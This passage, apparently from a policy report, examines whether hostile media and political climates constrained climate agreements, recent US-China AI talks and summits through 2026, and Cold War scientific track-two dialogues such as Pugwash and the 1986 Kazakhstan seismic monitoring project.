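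The US and China announced their 2014 climate deal when relations between them were frosty, a week after many supporters of climate action in Congress lost their seats. Opponents had no draft to attack during the nine months of talks, and once the deal was public, there was no vote in which they could defeat it. Secrecy had backfired in Copenhagen because Obama hid the text from governments whose consent he needed, but the people he hid it from in 2014 could not block the deal.

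One word nearly undid this work at the Paris conference in December 2015. The final draft said developed countries "shall" take the lead with cuts across their whole economies, where the Americans expected "should". "Shall" would have made the cuts an obligation, which would have forced the administration to send the agreement to a Republican Senate. Kerry, by now Secretary of State, told the French hosts that Obama could not support the agreement unless the word changed, as E&E News' *How the world solved the 'shall' crisis* reported. The French reportedly warned him that reopening the text could bring down the whole deal, according to the legal blog Balkinization (2015). After about 90 minutes of argument, they presented the change as a technical correction, which left some delegates uneasy.

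In *Is the Paris Agreement Historic?* (2015), the lawyer Daniel Bodansky thought the word made little practical difference to what countries would do, because the agreement relied on transparency and peer pressure. The exception, which he called "huge", was that Obama could join without approval from the Senate or Congress.

The 2015 Paris talks are better evidence for Schelling's argument than anything in the arms control cases. American negotiators used the Senate's hostility to convince other governments that voluntary pledges were the only deal available, and the European Union gave up its demand for binding cuts. Senate opposition had been less convincing in 1997, but by 2015 other governments had seen the United States stay out of Kyoto, and few could still think the senators were bluffing. But China did not want binding cuts either, so the Europeans might have had to give way even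 if the Senate had been friendly.

### What the workaround cost

| Agreement | Binding cuts | American approval needed | What the US did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto, 1997 | Rich countries only | Two-thirds of the Senate | Signed in 1998, rejected in 2001 |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | None | President alone | Supported it, but the conference did not adopt it |
| Paris, 2015 | None | President alone | Joined in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021, left in 2026 |

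Avoiding a Senate vote meant giving up binding emissions cuts, and it angered people who thought the Senate had a right to decide. One critic argued in a statement to the House Science Committee that the Paris Agreement had "all the hallmarks of a treaty". He also objected to a French minister's remark that Congress would refuse the deal if it got the chance. His complaint has some force, because a senator who votes no may be repeating hostile press coverage but may also be doing what voters asked.

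Obama also had to carry out the American pledge mostly through executive action, which his successor could undo. Donald Trump announced in 2017 that he would leave the agreement and began reversing Obama's climate policies. The exit took effect in November 2020. Joe Biden rejoined within weeks of taking office in 2021, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back, in January 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that the second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026.

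A Senate vote might not have prevented this. The Senate approved the 1992 convention, but the US is also due to leave that in 2027. Trump withdrew the US from the INF treaty in 2019, although the Senate had approved it almost unanimously. Senate approval makes it harder for an unwilling president to claim that the country never agreed, but it does not seem to stop one from leaving.

Legal form matters more for rejoining an agreement than for leaving it. Biden reversed the first US exit from the Paris Agreement with a signature, and a future president could do the same with the second. In November 2026, when the US sent no official delegation to the UN climate conference in Turkey, visiting Democrats promised that it would return to Paris "with humility" (Volcovici 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*). Other governments can believe them and still expect a later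 president to leave again. Kyoto had already made them doubt American promises for more than a decade.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

An American president can use the same workaround for less demanding AI agreements. The new US-China dialogue and incident channel needed no Senate vote, and joint declarations or voluntary reports on AI safety wouldn't either. The workaround is harder to use for the agreements that hostile coverage seems most likely to threaten, such as training limits checked by foreign inspectors. Obama could point to a convention that the Senate had already approved and to existing powers over cars and power stations. No comparable AI treaty exists, and a president would probably need a new law to make companies open their data centres to Chinese officials.

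An American exit would also do more damage to an AI agreement than to the Paris Agreement. The US produced about 13 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2015, so the other parties to Paris could carry on without it, though with less effect. A cap on AI training between the US and China would end the day either left. Leaving Paris takes a year from the date of notice, a short time in climate policy. Under an AI cap, several generations of models would fall within that year, and the remaining party would have to decide at once whether to start preparing its own models.

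Climate negotiators also had published numbers to argue about. In the 1997 debate, Byrd quoted forecasts that by 2015 China would burn 42 percent of the world's coal and the US 16 percent. Hagel, who disputed the science of warming, still accepted that China's emissions would overtake America's. Governments can review one another's climate pledges because outsiders can estimate emissions from fuel use. Nobody publishes similar figures for the computing power each company uses for training. Under a system of AI pledges without inspectors, governments would have much less evidence to review.

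Climate science was also much further along. By 2009 governments had been receiving assessments from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a UN scientific body, for two decades, which may be why one batch of emails changed so little. Research on how advanced AI might escape control is younger, and much of it comes from the companies that build the systems. Leaked messages that seemed to show researchers exaggerating a dangerous result could do more harm to AI talks, especially if they appeared weeks before a summit. Agreement on the science would not be enough, though, since Byrd accepted that the climate was changing and still led the Senate against the treaty.

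The most effective slogan of 1997 would work well against an AI cap that only the US and its allies had signed, but it would be harder to use against one that also bound China. Critics in Beijing could reverse the argument and complain, as developing countries did about climate, that the country that got ahead first now wanted everyone to stop.

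## AI summits and the US-China talks

Governments have held an international AI summit about once a year since 2023, and the United States and China have held separate talks on and off since May 2024. These meetings have produced almost entirely declarations, dialogues and communication channels. No government has accepted foreign inspectors or a cap on training.

### China's invitation to Bletchley

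Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China, and members of his own party objected. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to ask him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control. Seven weeks before the summit, British newspapers had reported the arrest of a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. Officials from some allied countries, including Japan, reportedly thought it was too early to include Beijing.

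Sunak kept China's invitation in place. In a speech the week before the summit, he said that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers, and that inviting China was right even if it wasn't easy. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the US, 26 other countries and the European Union.

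But the hosts limited China's participation. They reserved part of the second day for "like-minded" governments, which agreed with leading AI companies to test new models before release. China did not join that agreement, which was more practical than the declaration.

Bletchley is therefore a mixed case. Hostile coverage and hostile MPs did not keep China out of the summit, and Sunak seems to have suffered no lasting harm from ignoring them. The hostility may have helped to keep China out of the testing agreement, but officials had a good reason to exclude it regardless of the coverage, since such tests rely on weapons secrets that Britain would hardly have shared with China.

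### Paris, New Delhi and the Paris Call

China sent representatives to the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement, which the US and Britain signed. At the third, in Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI with about 60 other countries, but the US and Britain refused.

The American refusal is easy to explain without press coverage. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier and had revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". He said heavy regulation could kill a promising industry, and he warned other governments against buying technology from authoritarian regimes. The hostile language about a rival came from the vice president, and journalists reported it afterward.

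Britain's reasons are less clear. The government complained that the statement gave too little practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. It denied that it was following Washington. Some Labour MPs suspected that it was, and one told The Guardian that Britain had little room to do anything else. If they were right, the decision depended on the views of the American government and American AI companies rather than those of British newspapers. Much of the criticism in Britain after the summit was of the refusal to sign. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, said it had damaged the country's credibility on safe AI.

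There is no sign that hostile coverage of China or of the statement kept either country from signing. The statement asked for very little, so the refusals mostly reflect what the two governments wanted to be seen supporting.

The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, supports this interpretation. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told delegates that the US "totally" rejected global governance of AI, much as Trump would tell the UN seven months later. But the US then signed the summit's declaration, which contained only voluntary initiatives, as did China, Britain and more than 80 other governments. The administration evidently objects to being governed but is willing to sign voluntary agreements.

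In November 2026 French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, but the US and China did not. According to The Next Web, the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits.

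The Paris Call is a useful comparison for the US-China talks because its signatories are on good terms, and French newspapers were not going to accuse Macron of surrendering to Canada. Its text is still about as vague as those that rivals have signed, so hostility between the parties can't be the only reason AI agreements are vague.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials told reporters in advance that export controls and other measures to protect technology were not up for negotiation, and that they did not expect a joint statement. Afterward the White House said its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side said it had taken a stern position on American restrictions.

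Each government was speaking to its own public. An American official who announces before talks that nothing is negotiable is harder to accuse of making concessions. Such caution fits the view that hostile coverage constrains negotiators, but the chip controls were also Biden's own policy, and he did not want to trade them away.

Biden and Xi took the next step in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) describes this as an agreement that the two presidents signed. In fact, each government included the same statement in its own account of the meeting, which is weaker than a signed agreement.

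By the Lima meeting, Biden had little to fear from the press, because his party had lost the presidential election 11 days earlier and he was leaving office in January. If hostile headlines had been holding American negotiators back, one might expect Lima to have produced something bolder. But foreign governments also have less reason to bargain with a president who is about to leave, and two months is too short to negotiate much.

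The nuclear statement required no new concession from Biden, because the US, Britain and France had already made the same commitment publicly in 2022. China was the country that changed its position in Lima, and American newspapers are very unlikely to have been the reason it had waited.

### Beijing, May 2026

The two governments then held no official AI talks for about two years. Trump and Xi agreed to resume them in Beijing in mid-May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the Chinese Foreign Ministry's announcement four days after the summit ended. The article gave no date, agenda or list of participants for the talks. In July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that officials had still announced few details.

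American conservatives were calm about the summit. The Heritage Foundation, a think tank close to the Republican right, concluded in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) that the summit had produced few major new deals and left strategic competition unchanged. The conservative Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned dialogue without complaint as a way to discuss the risks of increasingly powerful models.

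Supporters of the talks defended them in terms of US rivalry with China. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, told an Asia Society event that dialogue was a matter of "self-preservation" for the US. She said Americans could use it to learn about China's successes and failures in AI, understand its vulnerabilities and find out how to "exploit" them.

This is probably an effective way to sell a dialogue to a suspicious American audience, and it is a small example of how a hostile climate can change the case made for a policy without stopping it. But Chinese officials can read it too, and one who wanted to share information about an AI accident would have to explain to colleagues why he was helping Americans find weaknesses. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared it was losing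 the race.

Chinese and American diplomats and science officials had run the Geneva round, but Fudan University researchers, citing Reuters, noted that trade negotiators on both sides were now coordinating the AI talks. The researchers saw some sense in this, since the trade teams met often and had a stable channel, but expected it to pull the dialogue towards export controls. This is a disadvantage for safety, because when the same people negotiate over tariffs, chips and AI accidents, either side can withhold cooperation on accidents to win concessions on chips.

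### Washington, September 2026

ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that American officials hoped for at least one round of talks devoted to AI before Xi came to Washington on 24 September. Their priority was a joint working group of officials with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate. After many delays, the two governments instead fitted AI into a meeting about trade and other matters between Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier.

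Pressure for a deal was unusually high. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that Trump and Xi could share a Nobel peace prize for an AI agreement, which he said would be "like a one-page document". The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) observed that worry about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the summit agenda. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026), Gewirtz and Sheehan thought that neither country was ready to slow down but that they still had plenty to discuss.

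At the meeting in New York, Bessent proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. By 21 September the idea was public, and Lawrence and Nitzberg (2026) reported for Fox Business, in *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement*, that Trump would now decide. The next day Trump told the UN that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

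On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" Hours later, standing beside him, Xi said the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg points out that Xi's statement closely echoed what speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before, which let Beijing present itself as the responsible party.

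Late on Friday 25 September, the White House published the results. CBS News reported that the two governments had also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and Chinese versions of the part about AI. They match almost clause for clause, so officials probably negotiated the wording together. But the American text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that will next meet "by November 2026", and the Chinese text to an "AI Dialogue" that will meet "in November 2026".

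The White House had said that both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because, according to The Korea Times, he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. China's own English text did not use the term. The difference is trivial, but it shows how two governments can agree to the same thing and describe it differently at home. That is easy when they agree to a dialogue, but it would be much harder with a limit on computing power, because both sides would need the same number.

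Kratsios soon wrote on X that the US was committed to dialogue, but that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He may have been reassuring conservatives who had heard Trump reject a globalist scheme and then seen him announce talks with Beijing. He may equally have been warning the UN and the G20, which the administration had also asked to leave AI alone.

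### Who objected to Xi's visit, and to what

ABC News' *Trump is giving China's Xi a warm welcome* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a hostile reception for Xi in Congress, where members of both parties criticised him in speeches, letters and hearings. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, called Xi a "brutal, unelected, and oppressive dictator" and said he would have advised against inviting him for such a lavish welcome. The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party released a video calling Xi the world's biggest opponent of freedom. Mitch McConnell and three other Republican senators pressed the administration to go ahead with arms sales to Taiwan.

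The AP reporter added that lawmakers have long found little downside to being hawkish on China. If so, an American politician would risk more by defending a concession than by attacking a rival.

But Wicker also said he hoped Trump would make progress with Xi on trade and AI. He was hostile to China but open to a deal. A researcher using a simple measure of "anti-China coverage" would have ranked his speech among the most hostile items that week and missed his support for the talks.

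IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026) lists AI among the subjects on which senators clashed, along with trade, religious freedom and Beijing's treatment of critics abroad. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes a press conference on the eve of the summit, where leading Democrats Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim feared that Trump would weaken export controls on chips and that the US would lose its lead in AI as a result.

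Some members of the same party wanted a more ambitious agreement. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* announces that Maria Cantwell joined 16 colleagues in urging Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on guardrails and global standards for developing, testing and using frontier models. Cantwell told a 2025 hearing that "we want to win against China". She apparently sees no contradiction, and there may not be one, since a country can try to win a contest and also want rules for it. Her case is evidence against treating race language as a reliable sign of opposition to an agreement.

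News coverage was mixed as well. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026), analysts warned that the two countries' race could drive humanity "off a cliff". This is also race framing, but the danger is the race itself, which threatens both countries. Most of the hostility recorded that week came from politicians, as indexing would predict. Nobody has counted the commentary, though, and talk radio, cable television and social media may have been harsher than the news reports.

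### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the main achievements of the trip (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included the pledge. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

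On its face the pledge covers far more than the Lima statement, because most military decisions have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Its exact scope is uncertain, however, because in the same interview Bessent referred first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and then to launching a "major military operation". A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version but might not break the others. Without a text, there is no way to know which version Xi accepted, or whether he accepted any of them in those words.

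The pledge came in a tense week for US-China relations. On the Monday before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Washington was also dealing with a scandal over alleged Chinese spying connected to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans were warning that the spread of Chinese AI threatened American economic security.

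The unwritten pledge is the deal most likely to have been weakened by hostile coverage, since a government that feared such coverage might well have avoided signing anything with China that week. But Bessent's behaviour doesn't fit this explanation well. He promoted the pledge on television, where critics were bound to notice it, and also said that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If he was worried about looking soft, he seems to have thought that this tough talk was enough protection.

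Military interests offer another explanation. Werbach argues that neither country is likely to give up AI tools for cyberattacks, recruiting spies or disrupting the other's systems. Both governments could therefore want a pledge that sounds reassuring but is too vague to restrict them.

### Whether a tough reputation made the talks possible

| Meeting | American public line | What the two sides agreed on AI | Form |
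|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Chip controls are not negotiable | Nothing specific | Separate statements |
| Lima, November 2024 | AI risks need managing | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Matching passages in separate statements |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The US must win the race | To hold a dialogue | Announcement with few details |
| Washington, September 2026 | No "globalist scheme", leave AI as it is | Regular dialogue, incident channel | Near-identical texts |
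| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The US must keep its lead | Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's account, no written text |

The record under Trump looks at first like a case of the hawk's advantage. He reached three agreements with Xi in six months while Republican senators were calling Xi a dictator. The White House dismissed the criticism. *Xi’s visit met with Republican criticism* (Talcott and Mueller 2026) quotes a spokeswoman who said that Trump was simply returning Xi's hospitality.

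The comparison with Biden weakens this interpretation. Biden, who was not known as a hawk, also got a dialogue and a statement on human control. The incident channel is new, but there is no sign that the Senate or the newspapers would have stopped Biden from setting one up. The US and the Soviet Union had a hotline from 1963, and few Americans see talking to an enemy in an emergency as a concession.

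Better evidence comes from how differently conservatives treated similar contacts with China. In April they had accused Bernie Sanders of being taken in by Chinese propaganda when he held a panel with two Chinese scientists. The Washington Examiner and Heritage did not criticize the administration in the same way for its dialogue with Chinese officials, who have far more power than the two scientists. Both the hawk's advantage and ordinary partisanship predict this difference, and no one could tell which explains it unless a Democratic president with a hawkish record made the same deal.

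Trump may no longer count as a hawk on China. After the Beijing summit his administration paused a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, and he called such sales a "very good negotiating chip". One person close to the White House told Talcott and Mueller that it was "weird" to lavish praise on Xi while calling China the country's biggest adversary. In the experiments by Mattes and Weeks, voters forgave a hawk for one conciliatory act, but they were not judging a president who had made several in a row, as Trump has. His reputation as a hawk may weaken with each one.

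### Whether coverage kept the deals thin

None of these agreements requires either country to stop doing anything. If hostile coverage is the reason, there should be some evidence that American officials wanted stronger commitments but held back because of how it would look.

American officials wanted a working group and a round of talks devoted to AI before Xi's visit, and they got neither. Fear of hostile press coverage explains neither failure well, because a meeting of technical officials would surely draw no more criticism than a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the president announces himself. Scheduling or bargaining problems seem more likely causes.

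Trump's own opinions explain much more. In September he told reporters in Ireland that "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026), and his administration had been rejecting international controls since Vance's speech in Paris. A president who doesn't want limits will not propose them, however friendly the press. If Trump had been following public opinion, he would have supported limits, since in polls that autumn large majorities of Americans wanted companies to slow down and supported independent safety standards.

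The president's opposition is partly connected to the story of an AI race, which he repeats and may well believe. But a president who believes the country is in a race he can win would refuse to sign a training cap even without hostile press coverage, and friendly coverage would not change his mind.

China also presents obstacles to an agreement that don't depend on what American journalists write. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, writing in *Triumph or Procrastination?* (Bresnick, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), found the modest outcome unsurprising. He wrote that Beijing suspects American talk of safety is a way to lock it into second place, and that it is optimistic about handling near-term risks by itself. He expects even the incident channel to be of little use, because China finds it hard to share information and communicate during a crisis.

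Xi's public language was warmer than Trump's, but there is no evidence that China offered more. One of Xi's main requests that week was looser chip controls, and according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), China had been criticising those controls for holding back its companies. Beijing could promise to keep AI under human control without giving anything up, as long as no one proposed a way to check. Trump's claim that China also wanted to leave things as they were may have been roughly accurate about policy, even if Xi would never have put it that way.

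Sarah Kreps, one of the political scientists behind the ratification model, similarly told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that strong joint action is very difficult because both have publicly called AI vital to global competition. Her explanation leaves some room for the view that public statements constrain leaders, but these statements came from the leaders themselves.

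Coverage may still have affected the details. Kratsios's warning about "drift" suggests he expected an attack, and no other explanation for the lack of a written pledge in Shenzhen is better documented. Biden's officials refused to discuss chip controls in 2024. Trump has since let China buy some advanced chips under licence, and Democrats' attacks on any further loosening could make it politically difficult to trade chips for a safety agreement. This could matter a great deal in future, because looser chip controls are what China most obviously wants in return.

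On present evidence, hostile coverage does little to explain why the AI agreements contain so little, but it could still matter for a more ambitious one. In theory, the press does its damage when a government tries to accept limits or inspectors, and neither Washington nor Beijing has tried. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Defining an AI incident in writing would be the most informative thing they could do there, because it would oblige each side to admit its failures to the other and give hostile commentators in both countries a specific sentence to attack.

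## Whether track-two dialogues have softened the effect

If American and Chinese officials try in Miami to define an AI incident, they can draw on years of unofficial meetings about the dangers of AI between scientists, former diplomats and retired officers from the two countries. It is unclear whether such meetings have ever helped governments agree despite hostile coverage, partly because they could help in three different ways.

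A track-two dialogue might make coverage less hostile, because journalists hear from people who have worked with the other side. It might make a deal less politically risky even if coverage stays harsh, for instance by giving a nervous senator evidence that the rival will allow inspections. Or it might give negotiators a proposal, worked out in private, that they can use when the politics allow. A dialogue can achieve one of these without the others. For example, a hostile Senate can still reject a treaty clause that scientists drafted years earlier.

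### Pugwash and its critics

The Pugwash conferences began in July 1957, when scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons. Cyrus Eaton, an American industrialist who wanted friendship with Moscow, paid for the meeting. Paul Rubinson's chapter in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), a history of the conferences, describes what followed in the United States.

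In 1961 Senator Thomas Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, led an investigation for the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee. Its staff reached 15 conclusions, which the Federation of American Scientists reprinted in its newsletter. The staff argued that the Soviet delegates were disciplined party members with far more political experience than the Americans, who came as individual scientists. They also complained of a "veil of secrecy", since the organisers had sent the full proceedings to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, but never published them in the United States.

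Two years later, during the hearings on the test ban treaty, conservative senators revived the attack, and the conferences gave the treaty's opponents a new argument. The senators said Soviet scientists at the 1960 conference in Moscow had lied to Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser, while their government was planning nuclear tests.

Some coverage was favorable. The New York Times praised Pugwash in an editorial in October 1964. But the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* renewed the scrutiny that year, and some of the suspicion persisted after the Soviet Union collapsed. After Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, *Perpetuating Pugwash Brainwash*, from the conservative group Eagle Forum, claimed that Eaton had insisted on holding most of the conferences abroad to avoid American reporters.

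Contact seems to have become politically riskier too. Kennedy had sent the conferences his greetings, and Lyndon Johnson did the same early in 1964. That September, Wiesner asked for another message and the White House refused. A State Department official had warned in a handwritten note that a greeting might harm Johnson in an election year "because of congressional criticisms of Pugwashery". This is a rare written record of officials dropping something because they expected an attack, but it was only a greeting, and Johnson had other motives, including a dislike of scientists who advised him on foreign policy. Rubinson finds little sign that the danger was real. The Congressional Record for 1963 and 1964 contains no comments on Pugwash, and Johnson won by a landslide.

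In 1966 Y. T. Li, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a study group of American and Chinese scientists. Bernard Feld, who led the American branch of Pugwash, liked the idea but expected the government to oppose it and the big foundations to refuse to fund it. He could only suggest holding the meetings in another country, such as France or Canada.

Feld's group had stopped taking Eaton's money because of Eaton's politics. In 1963 it approached about thirty foundations, and at least 22 refused. One colleague called the larger foundations "jittery". Others may have had ordinary reasons for refusing, and Feld noticed that many former supporters were by then giving to the civil rights movement.

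The political scientist Matthew Evangelista notes in his commentary on the same history that American and Soviet negotiators planning a joint research institute from 1966 took particular care not to associate it with Pugwash. The institute, meant to work on problems such as energy and pollution, opened in Austria in 1972.

### What reached the leaders

Pugwash was more successful as a source of ideas. Nine of its first eleven conferences covered some aspect of a nuclear test ban. After the 1958 conference, Wiesner told President Eisenhower's science advisers that a ban would not endanger the United States. After the Moscow conference, he reported to the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a test ban. He later wrote that his contacts with Soviet scientists had been very important to him in the White House.

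But much of the scientists' work concerned inspection. Kennedy and Khrushchev adopted the scientists' goal but avoided inspection by leaving underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. Evangelista also points out that experts of equal standing disagreed on technical questions such as how many inspections were enough. In his view, public outcry over fallout, rather than scientific consensus, made governments act.

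The strongest claim for Pugwash comes from the Soviet side. In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, Evangelista (2023) reports finding a 1972 assessment among the papers of the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov in the archives of the Russian Academy of Sciences. In this draft report to the Academy's leadership, Pugwash participants credited the group's proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. As participants, they had good reason to overstate its influence.

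The ABM Treaty is the best supported of the six. In the 1960s many Soviet officials considered missile defence harmless because it protects people. American scientists argued that it would push the other side to build more missiles. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty. Von Hippel (2013), a physicist who later worked with him, says that discussions of this kind helped lay the foundation for the ABM Treaty.

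In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista follows ideas shared between American and Soviet scientists from Khrushchev's time to Boris Yeltsin's. In a review, Abrams (2001) found the book's case powerful and noted that the foreign policy establishments of both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs. The publisher acknowledges in its description that many observers consider the scientists' influence negligible.

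Evangelista attributes the uneven results to differences between the two political systems. *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Spencer's notes on a 1994 conversation with him, records his view that outsiders found it hard to reach Soviet leaders, but that an idea the leaders liked would become policy. Khrushchev, for example, overruled his Foreign Ministry, which preferred more reliably communist organisations, after the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded him that Pugwash was worthwhile. American scientists could reach officials more easily but had to compete with everyone else trying to influence them.

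If this is right, track-two dialogues worked best where hostile press coverage mattered least. Unlike an American president, a Soviet leader who accepted an idea did not have to defend it to newspapers or senators. Nothing in the record of Pugwash suggests that it made defending such ideas easier for presidents.

The scientists could at least explain American politics to the Soviets. In April 1985, people in Moscow were worried about President Reagan's planned missile defences. Stone told them that new legal assurances would not stop the programme, and advised them to agree to cut offensive missiles, because Americans would then see no reason to pay for defences. In Putnam's terms, he was telling one side how to change what the other side's public would support.

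The Dartmouth conferences, which the magazine editor Norman Cousins started in 1960, brought together many of the same Americans and Soviets as Pugwash. The organisers tended to focus on regional conflicts, particularly in the Middle East, to set the conferences apart. Their most important contribution to arms control may have been Cousins's role in carrying messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1963, which is different from changing press coverage.

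### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Scientists acting unofficially came closest to changing American politics in a case that involved very little secrecy. By 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, and opponents of a test ban argued that the Soviets could hide underground explosions. On 28 May the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three seismic stations around each country's main test site.

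von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, give an account by three of the participants. Thomas Cochran of NRDC proposed the stations at a workshop in Moscow. Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who had become a close adviser to Gorbachev, obtained his government's approval over a weekend. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July.

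That day the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved the project and told its propaganda department to publish an interview with Velikhov in Pravda and show the station and its American scientists on television (CPSU CC, 1986). Soviet coverage therefore became friendlier because the party ordered it.

American coverage is harder to judge. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) counted dozens of national newspaper, magazine, radio and television stories, including a segment on the ABC programme 20/20. This shows that reporters were interested, but not that they had become less suspicious of Moscow. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, criticised the project publicly. The administration also refused to let Soviet seismologists visit the planned sites in Nevada unless they first watched a demonstration of its preferred method of measuring explosions.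 In July, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, Cochran had expected them there by November, but they went two years later.

The best evidence that the political risk fell is that on 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. It was the first time the House had passed a binding moratorium. NRDC reported that several moderate members, including Les Aspin, thought the project might signal a real change in the Soviet attitude to verification. Von Hippel and his co-authors say that the Soviet display of openness had a dramatic effect on the House.

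The bill's design also helped. Christopher Paine, the congressional aide who devised it, made the American halt depend on a Soviet one. In *Christopher Paine Oral History*, he explains that he wanted to avoid the charge of "unilateral disarmament", which opponents made against every attempt at restraint. The result surprised even supporters of a test ban. The monitors made a mutual halt more credible and the wording made it easier to defend, so it is difficult to say how many votes each won.

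The gain was also limited. Congressional negotiators dropped the measure in October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland. Supporters needed six more years to find enough votes in the Senate, and by the time George H. W. Bush signed a moratorium in October 1992, the Soviet Union no longer existed. Official diplomacy could also explain the change in opinion. Van der Vink and Paine report that the two governments' negotiations from 1982 to 1990 on verifying older testing treaties also changed attitudes to Soviet compliance.

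The demonstration also left the technical argument unsettled. The planned stations could have detected explosions of a few tons on the test site, less than a hundredth of the one-kiloton threshold in the House bill. Yet doubts about detecting very small Russian tests helped defeat the comprehensive test ban in the Senate in 1999.

Velikhov and Cochran used the same method again in 1987, when they took three members of the House and two American journalists to Kazakhstan and then to a large radar station in Siberia that the US government said violated the ABM Treaty. The visitors concluded that it was an early-warning radar, unsuited to directing a battle. But the treaty did not allow one at that location, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation. The visit made the radar look less threatening but did not clear the Soviet Union of cheating. This is some evidence that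 the visitors were not just an audience for propaganda.

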